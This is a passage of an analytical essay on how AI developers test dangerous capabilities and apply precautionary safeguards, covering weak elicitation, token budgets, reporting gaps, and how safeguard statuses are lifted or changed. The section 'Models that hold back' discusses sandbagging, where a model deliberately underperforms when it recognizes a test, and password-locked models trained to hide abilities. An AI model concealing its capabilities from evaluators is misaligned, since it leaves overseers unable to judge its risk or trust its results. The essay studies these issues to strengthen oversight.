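The main reply is that nobody else is in a position to know. Outsiders see only the released models, and Mowshowitz points out that these make a much weaker case for a general acceleration than the released and internal models together. An outside assessment therefore requires access to the company, which Anthropic gave METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

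This kind of access is an improvement on a staff survey, but it has not yet allowed outsiders to check the findings. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would make the danger worse.

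OpenAI had even more control over the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, and it had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR said it had changed no conclusions as a result but warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

McCandlish's argument is a good reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold a survey's wording, the first answers to it, or the level of acceleration at which a company will act. Anthropic could publish the last three before it tests its next model without telling competitors how to build one.

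## Weak elicitation and the reliability of the warning

A precautionary default takes effect when a developer can't rule out that a model is over a threshold, so it works only if the tests give the developer some reason for doubt. If testers elicit much less capability from a model than a skilled attacker would, the model can look clearly safe. The developer can then release the model under ordinary safeguards without breaking any rule.

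Stricter statistics don't correct for weak elicitation. Suppose a model completes an attack exercise 60% of the time with good tools, and the developer considers a 50% success rate dangerous. Testers run the exercise 100 times without those tools, and the model succeeds 5 times. The 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 10%, far below 50%, so the model passes even a rule-out standard. Running the exercise another 900 times would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure, because the upper bound accounts for chance but not for the missing tools, which affect every attempt.

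Weak elicitation can only understate a model's capabilities, so it can make a dangerous model look safe. A high score can mislead for other reasons, such as cheating or memorized answers, but a model that reaches a threshold without either while using poor tools would presumably reach it with good ones too. The objection that elicitation was weak therefore applies to reassuring results, which are the ones that allow a developer to do nothing.

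### How a test understates a model

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions. It possesses the ability if some prompt would bring out those answers without supplying the ability itself. The prompt can ask the model to translate like a professional, for example, but can't include a French–English dictionary. Testers can't try every prompt, so they can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability. The elicitation gap includes this difference as well as what a model could do with better tools or a little more training.

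Poor prompts and missing tools can hide most of what a model can do. Meta got low scores on a set of hacking tests called CyberSecEval 2 and concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Other researchers repeated the tests with step-by-step reasoning and tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, describes the case in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. Meta later listed the missing reasoning and tools as a limitation but kept its method.

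A model's score also depends on how many attempts it is allowed. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) reports that Google DeepMind first published a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to give the model several attempts. Allowing several attempts is fair when users can tell which answer is best, as a programmer often can by running the code.

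Anthropic's 2023 tests of autonomous action allowed for weak elicitation by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a 10% success rate easily. Under this rule, a model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one try would pass about 65% of the tasks, enough to cross Anthropic's 50% yellow line. With a single try at each task, it would pass about 10%. By the time of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic was scoring the software-bug test SWE-bench Verified on single attempts.

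Testers also limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model can read and write. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, a practice cyberattack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. According to AISI, no model it tested could complete the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. With 2.5 million, the limit AISI used for a set of shorter exercises, every model would have failed however many times AISI ran the test.

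A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may decline a question it could have answered, and the tester records a failure. Software bugs can also produce false failures. While preparing METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks.

These losses compound. If a model could solve 60% of a set of tasks, but fails half of those because it lacks tools and refuses a third of the other half, it will score only 20%.

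### How large the gap can be

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted gains from different techniques into a common unit. For each technique, they estimated how much more training computation a model would need to reach the same score without it. If it would need five times as much, the technique has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. The table shows some of their estimates.

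| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Above 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | About the same |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| Having copies of a model share out tasks, keep notes and learn from mistakes | Above 10 on a programming test | About 80 times |
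| Having a second model choose the best of 100 answers | Above 26 on a mathematics test | 200 times |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. An attacker who cannot afford to train a leading model might therefore still be able to improve one.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they put little confidence in any single estimate. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does best. Some of the larger models used for comparison were poorly trained for their size, which inflated the gains, and the estimates for step-by-step reasoning were much lower with data from other models. Developers have since adopted many of these techniques, and gains that testers already capture aren't part of the elicitation gap. The survey is good evidence that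 cheap improvements after training can be large, but it doesn't show how much current tests miss.

More recent measurements exist for cyberattacks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a collaboration with the security company Irregular, concluded that testers need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. AISI also measures the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete, in human working time. According to The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, this length doubles every 67 to 91 days when AISI allows 2.5 million tokens, but every 40 to 50 days when it allows 50 million.

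The trend is steeper at the higher budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens. A developer therefore can't measure the elicitation gap once and apply the same correction to its next model. If a model is three doublings short of a dangerous level, the developer would forecast roughly 200 to 270 days until that level is reached using the low-budget trend, but only 120 to 150 using the high-budget trend. OpenAI depends on this kind of forecast to decide when to begin work on safeguards.

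By contrast, METR found no statistically significant difference in performance between its own general-purpose scaffolds and Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. Sceptics had suggested that METR underestimated models by not using these tools. METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Code and GPT-5 with Codex, and compared the results with those from its usual scaffolds. In repeated random samples of the results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time and Codex beat it 14.5% of the time.

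METR also raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the result barely changed. This is compatible with AISI's findings. AISI started from a much smaller budget and compared it with one 20 times larger, while METR's 8 million tokens may already have been enough for most tasks the model could complete. The two organizations also tested different skills.

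METR's result is good evidence that a popular commercial scaffold doesn't automatically reveal much more ability. It doesn't show that METR found everything the models could do, because both setups might have missed the same abilities. Developers designed Claude Code and Codex mainly for people who check the work as it happens, and GPT-5 sometimes ended its test by offering further help, although no user was present. A scaffold built for one kind of attack might do much better, just as Anthropic's experimental scaffold did when Claude Opus 4.6 had to speed up a program.

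A larger token budget also won't help when the tasks are too short. In May 2026 AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in its set of shorter cyber exercises, even with 2.5 million tokens. The longest would take a person 12 hours, so testers needed longer tasks to find the models' limits.

### The effect on a safety buffer

Even a modest elicitation gap can cancel out a safety buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for testing at every 4x increase in effective compute and set a 6x buffer. A model that just missed the warning could gain 4x in effective compute before the next test and still be 1.5x short of the threshold.

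If the tests miss a 2x improvement, perhaps because attackers have a better scaffold than the testers, the model that seemed 6x short of the threshold is really only 3x short. By the next test its capability has grown 4x, so it is already a third over the threshold when the developer gets the first warning.

The developer could restore the margin by doubling the buffer to 12x or by testing at every 2x increase. If it also needs three months to prepare safeguards while effective compute grows tenfold a year, it needs a buffer of about 14x, twice what it would need without the gap. If the tests missed all of a 5x gap, a 6x buffer would shrink to 1.2x. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed exceeded 5x.

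The gap does less harm if the developer set its warning level using the same weak methods. Suppose it knows from experience that models scoring 50% on its own tests give real attackers little help. The 50% figure already reflects its testers' poor scaffold, so the developer doesn't need to correct for the scaffold separately. But this requires evidence about what attackers can do with models near the threshold, and a developer has little of it before building such a model. AISI's results also suggest that a warning level based on an older model could be too high for a newer one.

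### Fine-tuning as a remedy

To find out whether fine-tuning can close the gap, testers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training small language models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to answer well only if the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance when given the password.

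Fine-tuning worked well when the researchers had good examples to train on. A single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers, such as programming, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked other abilities, even ones hidden behind different passwords.

Training on poor examples recovered less of the model's ability than training on good ones. When the examples came from a weaker model, the trained model did better than the weaker one but never reached its own full ability, however many examples it saw. Testers who had only poor examples but could recognize a good answer could still recover most of the ability by rewarding good answers, provided the examples weren't too poor.

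Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is effective for current models but may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people writing the training examples. This limitation matters most at the highest thresholds, because no human team can write an ideal demonstration of superhuman research, and a developer may not want to write one for weapons work. The experiments also don't measure what a model might gain from tools and scaffolds.

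OpenAI's 2023 framework promised to test versions of each model fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company ignored this promise. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI matches its testing to the access it expects people to have, for example by fine-tuning a model if it plans to release the weights. The framework can apply again if OpenAI later lets customers fine-tune an existing model.

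Testing without fine-tuning is reasonable for estimating what customers can do with a model they can't modify. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them. OpenAI uses the same capability finding to decide how well to protect the weights, so this kind of testing could lead it to protect them too weakly.

### What developers' reports leave out

Outsiders usually can't tell from a published result how large the gap is. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, argues that a claim about a model's ability is only a claim about a test setup unless the testers report how they elicited that ability.

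In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly failed to explain why their results showed that their models were safe, particularly for biology and cyberattacks. He also thought that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were.

His clearest example is OpenAI's o3. OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but had not reached that level. It published results from four biology tests. One test was close to saturation, and on the others o3 matched or clearly beat the experts. A model over the threshold could have produced these results, yet OpenAI didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that o3 had crossed it. In July 2025 it began treating a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

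In cybersecurity, OpenAI said its models did not do well enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous, but it did not say what percentage they would have to solve. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them without internet access. On one set of cyber exercises, Anthropic reported only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three exercises. For biology, Google published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores.

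Stein-Perlman admits that his examples of poor elicitation are cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large gaps have occurred but not that they are typical. One commenter on his article defended the companies' high pass marks, arguing that current tests don't require a long memory or learning on the job and so overstate how useful a model is in practice. That overstatement could offset weak elicitation, but nobody has shown that the two errors are of similar size. Better scaffolds can also give a model notes and other memory aids, so the memory limitation may not last.

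Other reviews support the complaint about missing information. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omitted important context, including the testers' conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM reporting standard and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited.

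Outside testers can have the same difficulty. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and further development along the same trend posed low risk for the dangers it studied. It relied on its own tests, on reading the model's written reasoning, and on OpenAI's account of how well the tests had drawn out the model's abilities. METR disclosed this, so readers who don't trust OpenAI's account can discount the finding, but they can't check the account themselves.

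Reporting has improved in some respects. OpenAI's biology results for GPT-6 Astra show how much the treatment of refusals mattered. Readers would need similar comparisons for scaffolds, token budgets and numbers of attempts to judge the rest of the gap.

### A disputed research score

A disagreement over Claude Sonnet 3.7 shows how hard it can be to tell poor elicitation from a difference in method. Anthropic said it had shown that the model could not do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Under version 2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that failed such tasks had reached neither AI research threshold.

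Part of the evidence came from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, on which a score of 1 corresponds very roughly to an expert's performance. On some of these tasks, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. That is 0.30 above Anthropic's score for the same model, or ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models.

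Anthropic said that because of differences in infrastructure, "the scores we measure are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores", and that it aimed to reduce these differences in future. Stein-Perlman objected that Anthropic should have discussed METR's result and explained how much of the gap between the scores came from poorer elicitation. If most of it did, he argued, Anthropic's scores meant little. He also pointed out that Anthropic had run one task only four times, although the results varied widely. But he acknowledged that METR's way of reporting scores was complicated and that he hadn't investigated it.

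Anthropic's answer doesn't settle whether its low score reflects poor elicitation. It does if Anthropic's system cut the model off too early or gave it worse tools, since an outside user wouldn't face the same obstacles. If METR instead combined scores from several attempts differently, both figures could be correct. Anthropic could have found out by running Sonnet 3.6 with METR's setup and then changing the scaffold, the time limit and the number of attempts one at a time.

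METR's score for Sonnet 3.6 was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's, or about 2.4 times as high. As a rough correction, adding 0.30 to Sonnet 3.7's score raises it from 0.24 to 0.54, and multiplying it by 2.4 gives about 0.58. Both results are well below 1, the score for expert level and the only reference point Anthropic gave, so its conclusion could still have been right. But they are more than twice the published score, and Anthropic didn't say what score would correspond to tasks of two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman was therefore right that the published score couldn't support the conclusion by itself, although he didn't show that the conclusion was false.

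The dispute soon mattered less, because Anthropic's later models passed most of the company's own research tests.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The developers recognize that tests can understate a model's capabilities. OpenAI aims to measure everything that attackers in its threat model could get a model to do, so it tests with the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also treats any single round of results as a lower bound, because scaffolds and prompting keep improving, and says it takes this uncertainty into account.

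A lower bound on a model's success rate can show that the model is over a threshold, but showing that it is below one requires an upper bound. If testers show that a model can succeed at least 60% of the time and the threshold is 50%, the model is over it. If they show only that it can succeed at least 20% of the time, the true figure could be 30% or 70%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

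OpenAI's framework nevertheless lets the Safety Advisory Group conclude that a model is below a threshold when its scores stay under the indicative thresholds. This is consistent with treating scores as lower bounds only if the group first allows for what the tests may have missed. The framework doesn't say how large this allowance should be, and even a small one can bring a score up to the threshold. On one of Astra's tests for Critical capability in biology, a score 14% higher would have reached it.

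Testers can estimate an upper bound on a model's score by increasing their effort until the results stop improving. For example, a model might solve 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 28% with 2 million, 31% with 4 million and 32% with 8 million. More tokens would probably add little, so a developer could reasonably use 40% as an upper bound for that scaffold. If the scores were instead 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, the developer would have no basis for setting an upper bound.

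This method has a weakness when a model scores zero. The models that AISI tested on The Last Ones would have shown a flat line at zero for every budget from 1 million to 29 million tokens. Partial credit for stages of an attack can help, because it may reveal progress before the model completes the whole exercise. Testers also have to vary the scaffold, tools and training, since a model may stop improving with one setup and do much better with another. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, according to its list of research.

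Google tries to test a model with suitable scaffolding, computation and other aids, so that the test covers the systems people are likely to build with it and not only the model by itself. This is a sound aim, but Google doesn't commit to a particular amount of computation or to showing that more wouldn't change the result.

Stein-Perlman reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently set off Google's cyber alert by completing 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, without internet access. He expected it to do much better with a better scaffold and tools. The alert was sound, because better elicitation could only have raised the score. But Google also concluded that the model had not reached the critical level, and to justify that, it needed to be confident that better tools would not take the model there.

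### Triggers that don't depend on a score

Weak elicitation matters less when a developer applies safeguards for reasons other than test results. Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 safeguards on its next top model before it had that model's results. It now plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections continuously, so a low biology score on a new model would not lead it to remove them. Google can use expert assessments and other information in its alert thresholds, and it also considers outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

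Expert judgement helps only if the experts have evidence that the tests missed. OpenAI relied partly on such judgement in its August 2026 decision on Astra. Experts who have worked with a model on real software may notice abilities that a fixed exercise doesn't measure. But if they use the same restricted version and scaffold as the automated tests, their judgement could be wrong for the same reason.

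Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers may need smaller buffers and less exhaustive testing if they monitor how customers use a model and block dangerous improvements. This can work for a model the company hosts, because staff can see someone building a new attack tool and cut off access. It can't help after someone steals the weights, and it doesn't protect against a danger during development, when OpenAI's Critical safeguards have to begin.

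Treating every new leading model as over the threshold would be the most dependable trigger. This is practical for the threshold on known biological weapons, because the main developers already have suitable filters, but much less practical for thresholds that could require a company to halt development or build security it doesn't yet have. Once a developer routinely applies the safeguards for one threshold, accurate elicitation matters mainly for the next threshold up, where a missed danger is likely to do more harm.

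Stein-Perlman doubts that test results affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If he is right, weak elicitation does less harm than it seems to, and better tests would also do less good. Anthropic's early decision on ASL-3 fits his view, but OpenAI's handling of Astra does not. OpenAI restricted work on the model within a day of concluding from the tests and expert assessments that it might be Critical.

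### Models that hold back

A model might also do worse than it could because it recognizes that it is being tested. The usual remedies for weak elicitation may then not be enough, since better tools won't raise the score of a model that avoids using them.

OpenAI calls this sandbagging and lists it as a research category, an area it studies but doesn't yet track with formal thresholds. One of its proposed responses is the conservative upper bound mentioned earlier. For example, if a model solves 42 of 100 tasks and testers find signs that it held back on 30 of the 58 it failed, the developer could count all 30 as solved and use a score of 72%.

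This would be a strong precaution, and clearer than OpenAI's general promise to take uncertainty into account. But testers have to detect the sandbagging first. If they notice it on only 5 of the 30 tasks, the corrected score is 47%, below a 50% threshold. OpenAI also describes the measure as a potential response, so its framework doesn't require it.

The password experiments are somewhat encouraging because fine-tuning recovered deliberately hidden abilities from small models. But Greenblatt and colleagues had trained those models to imitate a weaker model, and they were not trying to resist further training. It might be harder to recover an ability that a more capable model was trying to hide.

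## How a precautionary status is confirmed, lifted or changed

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, it promised to keep testing the model and said it "may remove or adjust" the safeguards if it concluded that the model was below the weapons threshold. In principle, a precautionary status lasts only until the developer has better evidence, which either confirms that the model is over the threshold or shows that it is far enough below it for ordinary safeguards.

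OpenAI confirmed Astra's cybersecurity status within a month, but confirmation in biology has been much slower. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025 and was still calling the designation precautionary for Astra fourteen months later. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still had no firm answer about its own models' biology capabilities. Biology is harder to test directly because staff can't let a novice try to make a real weapon, whereas they can give a model a real browser to attack and see within days whether it succeeds.

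### Lifting a status

No developer appears to have publicly withdrawn a precautionary status. Anthropic's record of policy changes up to July 2026 includes no withdrawals. A company could still have loosened the safeguards on an older model without announcing it.

It would be unsurprising if no developer had ever lifted a precautionary status. Under Anthropic's May 2025 policy, the company could return Opus 4 to ordinary safeguards only by showing that the model did not need stronger ones, which it had been unable to do at release. That case had to include a forecast of how much the test results might improve with better elicitation, so one reassuring test would not have been enough.

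A company also gains little by making that case. Suppose a laboratory trial takes eight months and the company replaces its top model every four. By the time the trial clears the first model, the company has released two stronger ones, and the trial doesn't show whether they are safe. The company still has to run its filters for the newer models, so it saves only the cost of filtering the old model's shrinking traffic.

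An old model can also become more dangerous after a trial clears it, because outsiders keep finding better tools and prompts. The developer can then restore its filters quickly, but it can't recover weights stolen while security was weaker. Filters are therefore better candidates for lifting than security measures.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. This review covered whether the safeguards were still suitable but not whether the model still needed them, so Anthropic had no deadline for settling Opus 4's status.

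A developer may also switch safeguards off for a particular purpose without changing a model's status. OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, as part of its testing procedure, when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios, OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. Testers often have good reason to remove safeguards, but they then need other protections, such as a test environment the model can't leave.

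### How later Claude models inherited the safeguards

Anthropic's next top models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, also had ASL-3 security. The burden of proof in the 2025 policy made this close to automatic, because if Anthropic couldn't rule out that one model had reached the threshold, ruling it out for a stronger model with the same tests would be even harder. A new model that was not "notably more capable" than the last fully tested one needed no further testing. Only a clearly weaker model, such as Claude Sonnet 4, had a realistic chance of staying under ordinary safeguards.

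Version 3 of the policy, in February 2026, removed the link to test results for known weapons. Anthropic now says that details of its ASL-3 protections may change, but that they will remain at least as robust. The available evidence suggests that it has kept them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes bug bounties between 20 April and 11 September 2026 that paid outsiders to find jailbreaks for its biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic compared the results with those of its new automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it wanted to match or exceed the participants' combined findings. It declared this goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The company judged its own success, but it would have had little reason to do this work on safeguards it meant to drop.

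However, the threshold behind the safeguards has changed. The successor to CBRN-3 leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons and covers only chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic calls this threshold CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. It treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. Treating CB-1 as reached is a decision about safeguards and doesn't mean that an experiment has shown novices making weapons with Claude's help.

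Anthropic revised its definition of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. A model now reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and so design and deploy a weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team Anthropic has in mind has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The equivalent threshold in 2025, CBRN-4, concerned help to moderately resourced state programmes. Whether a model counted as below the threshold therefore depends on which definition was in force.

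Crossing the threshold also has milder consequences now. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, including security against theft by states. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share recommendations with policymakers. Its recommendations for the whole industry include security against more capable attackers. These changes make a false alarm at CB-2 less burdensome, which should make it easier for Anthropic to act on a borderline result. But if the model really is over the threshold, the public gets less protection than it would have under the 2025 policy.

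Reassuring findings also carry over from one model to the next. Under OpenAI's framework, a model distilled or fine-tuned from one found to be below High ordinarily needs no additional safeguards unless there is reason to believe that its capability has risen significantly. Google repeats its full assessment for a later version only if the model has materially improved and the improvement could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. These rules avoid a great deal of repeated testing, but if testers failed to draw out the first model's abilities, developers may clear its successors on the basis of a wrong result.

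### Moving an alert threshold

Safeguards can also change because a developer moves the alert threshold. When Google raises the threshold for a model it considers far from the critical level, it says it does so to keep the safety buffer appropriate.

Suppose Google sets an alert at a score of 40 on a cyber test and believes a score of about 70 would correspond to the critical level. A new model scores 42. Specialists find that it still can't do several things a serious attack requires, and recent versions have improved by only 5 points between assessments. If Google leaves the alert at 40, every later version will set it off, and staff will learn nothing from it. If Google moves it to 55 and models keep improving at the same rate, the next alert will still come at least two assessments before the critical level.

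This is the case for allowing changes, and the repeated cyber alerts for Google's Pro models make it stronger.

A higher alert threshold leaves less margin for an unexpectedly large improvement. If the next version improves by 20 points instead of 5, a model that scored 54 could reach 74 by the next assessment. It would pass the critical level without having set off the new alert, whereas the old threshold would already have triggered one.

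Google also has an interest in the outcome when it changes the alert threshold, because a lower threshold means more work and possibly a delay. Its staff could raise the threshold from 40 to 50, then 60, then 65, each time arguing reasonably that the latest model had not reached the critical level. The judgement that a model is "distant" from that level is also unreliable if elicitation is weak.

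Google could limit these dangers by applying a new threshold only to later models, so that the model that set off the alert still gets the full response. It could also publish the old and new thresholds and its reasons for the change. Its framework gives no figures for any alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether Google has ever changed one.

### What version 3 changed at Anthropic

Changing an alert threshold affects one warning. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite changed what the company has to do about borderline results in general.

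| Situation | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic can't show that a model is far enough below a threshold | It must act as though the model has crossed the threshold | It must discuss in a Risk Report whether it believes it has crossed the threshold |
| The matching safeguards aren't ready | It must use equally strong interim measures, or else withdraw the model or delete the weights | It must delay only in certain competitive situations |
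| A model proves to be below the threshold for known weapons | It may remove the ASL-3 safeguards | It plans to keep the ASL-3 protections anyway |
| Anthropic changes its safeguards | It must re-approve them at least once a year | It must report noteworthy changes, generally in a later Risk Report |

When Anthropic is unsure whether a model has a dangerous capability, the new rule mainly requires the company to explain itself, whereas the old rule could require it to spend money or withdraw a product. The exception is known chemical and biological weapons, where the uncertainty makes little difference because the company plans to keep its protections anyway.

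Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose. That is a fair defence of rewriting the policy openly, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic had to drop the duty at thresholds where it could put the safeguards in place, as it could with ASL-3.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, counts the rewrite among Anthropic's retreats because it drops unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of the company's costly decisions, including its biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. Those decisions show that Anthropic sometimes takes precautions at its own expense, but they don't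 address Calvin's point about what the company has promised to do in the future.

Anthropic has revised version 3 four times. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. It had always had this freedom, which does not replace a duty to pause.

The July revision matters more for borderline results because it narrowed the threshold for automated research. Suppose AI capabilities normally improve by 10 points a year. A chip shortage would cut this to 5, but AI tools double the pace and bring it back to 10. Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed, because overall progress hasn't sped up. It wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and argues that in such a case the trend might continue. But if the shortage ended while AI kept doubling the pace, progress could jump to 20 points a year with little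 warning.

It is also unclear what follows when Anthropic finds that this threshold has been met. An outside review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it concludes the model itself crosses the threshold. If the finding it reported to investors in November 2026 concerns the company's overall progress rather than a particular model, Anthropic could argue that the review isn't required yet.

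Before version 3, Anthropic had also relaxed rules that it found hard to follow. When it replaced its first policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that its tests in one subject were not designed to establish the 6x buffer. The new policy relaxed both rules.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's framework lets it respond to a less careful rival's release by changing the safeguards for a threshold, without changing a model's status. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world and limit how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

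OpenAI can release a Critical model if it considers the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra. A rival's behaviour can change only how strong those safeguards have to be. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which wrongly makes the clause about rivals sound like an exception to a ban on Critical models.

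Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of dangerous biology requests and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI might lower its own to 80% and argue that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. The clause would require OpenAI to remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. If the rival later improved its filters to 90%, OpenAI would have to raise its own again, if the requirement to remain more protective still applies.

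These conditions should stop OpenAI from becoming less careful than the least careful developer, but they allow it to be only slightly more careful. Google's framework sets a weaker limit because it lets Google accept security for a model's weights that only matches what other companies give similar models.

OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" that the situation has arisen. This should be very hard in biology, because OpenAI would have to show that a rival's model has a capability it has struggled to confirm in its own. A strict reading would therefore make the clause almost unusable for borderline models, while a loose one would let OpenAI weaken safeguards on less evidence than it would need to show that a model is dangerous. OpenAI could settle which reading applies in the promised revision of its framework.

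Competitors' behavior can tighten Anthropic's commitments as well as loosen them. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, it will at least match their protection, delaying its own models until it can. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but won't necessarily delay. Neither promise applies when competitors are careless, and Anthropic can then justify going ahead partly by comparing its models with theirs. If it judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publish that comparison and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

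### What the safeguards cost

Developers have published few measurements of the overhead that precautionary safeguards add. Anthropic gave none when it announced the ASL-3 safeguards. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20%. With a fixed supply of chips, a company with that overhead could run only about 83% (100/120) of the work it ran before.

Users lose more when a safeguard stops useful work. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse or for unauthorized behaviour by the model. According to Axios, such mistakes could slow, pause or stop tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or OpenAI's programming tool Codex may be able to review the flagged action, but for developers who connect to Astra through their own software, the task stops.

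A monitor's errors disrupt long tasks most because each step is another chance for a false alarm. Even a monitor that seems very accurate on single requests can make a model unreliable for a day's work. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one legitimate action in 1,000, and a task takes 500 actions. If the errors are independent, the task has about a 39% chance of at least one interruption. Cutting the error rate to one in 10,000 would reduce this to about 5%.

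Security specialists who can't get into OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders lose much more, because the standard safeguards stop most of their exploit work.

These burdens affect whether a developer extends a precaution. Extending one is easier than starting one because the filters already exist, but running costs grow with use, and customers who keep triggering false alarms can move to a competitor.

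The drawbacks of precautionary safeguards are also easier to see than the benefits. Staff can count blocked customers and hours of computing time, but if an attack never happens, they usually can't tell whether the safeguards prevented it. They also rarely learn that a precaution was unnecessary, because that would require the proof of safety they lacked when they adopted it. People who argue against loosening the filters will therefore have mostly a threat model to set against the other side's figures.

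A company under this pressure is more likely to adjust its safeguards than to withdraw a model's status. It can narrow a filter, exempt more trusted users or require stronger evidence before stopping a task. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group already tries to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. Many such changes are improvements, such as when a filter blocks fewer vaccine researchers but just as many attackers. But several small changes could weaken the protection while the model's official status stays the same. Anthropic may not report a change until its next Risk Report, up to six months later. Outsiders could tell whether a filter had improved or weakened only if developers published, after each significant change, how many legitimate requests it blocks and how many dangerous ones it misses.
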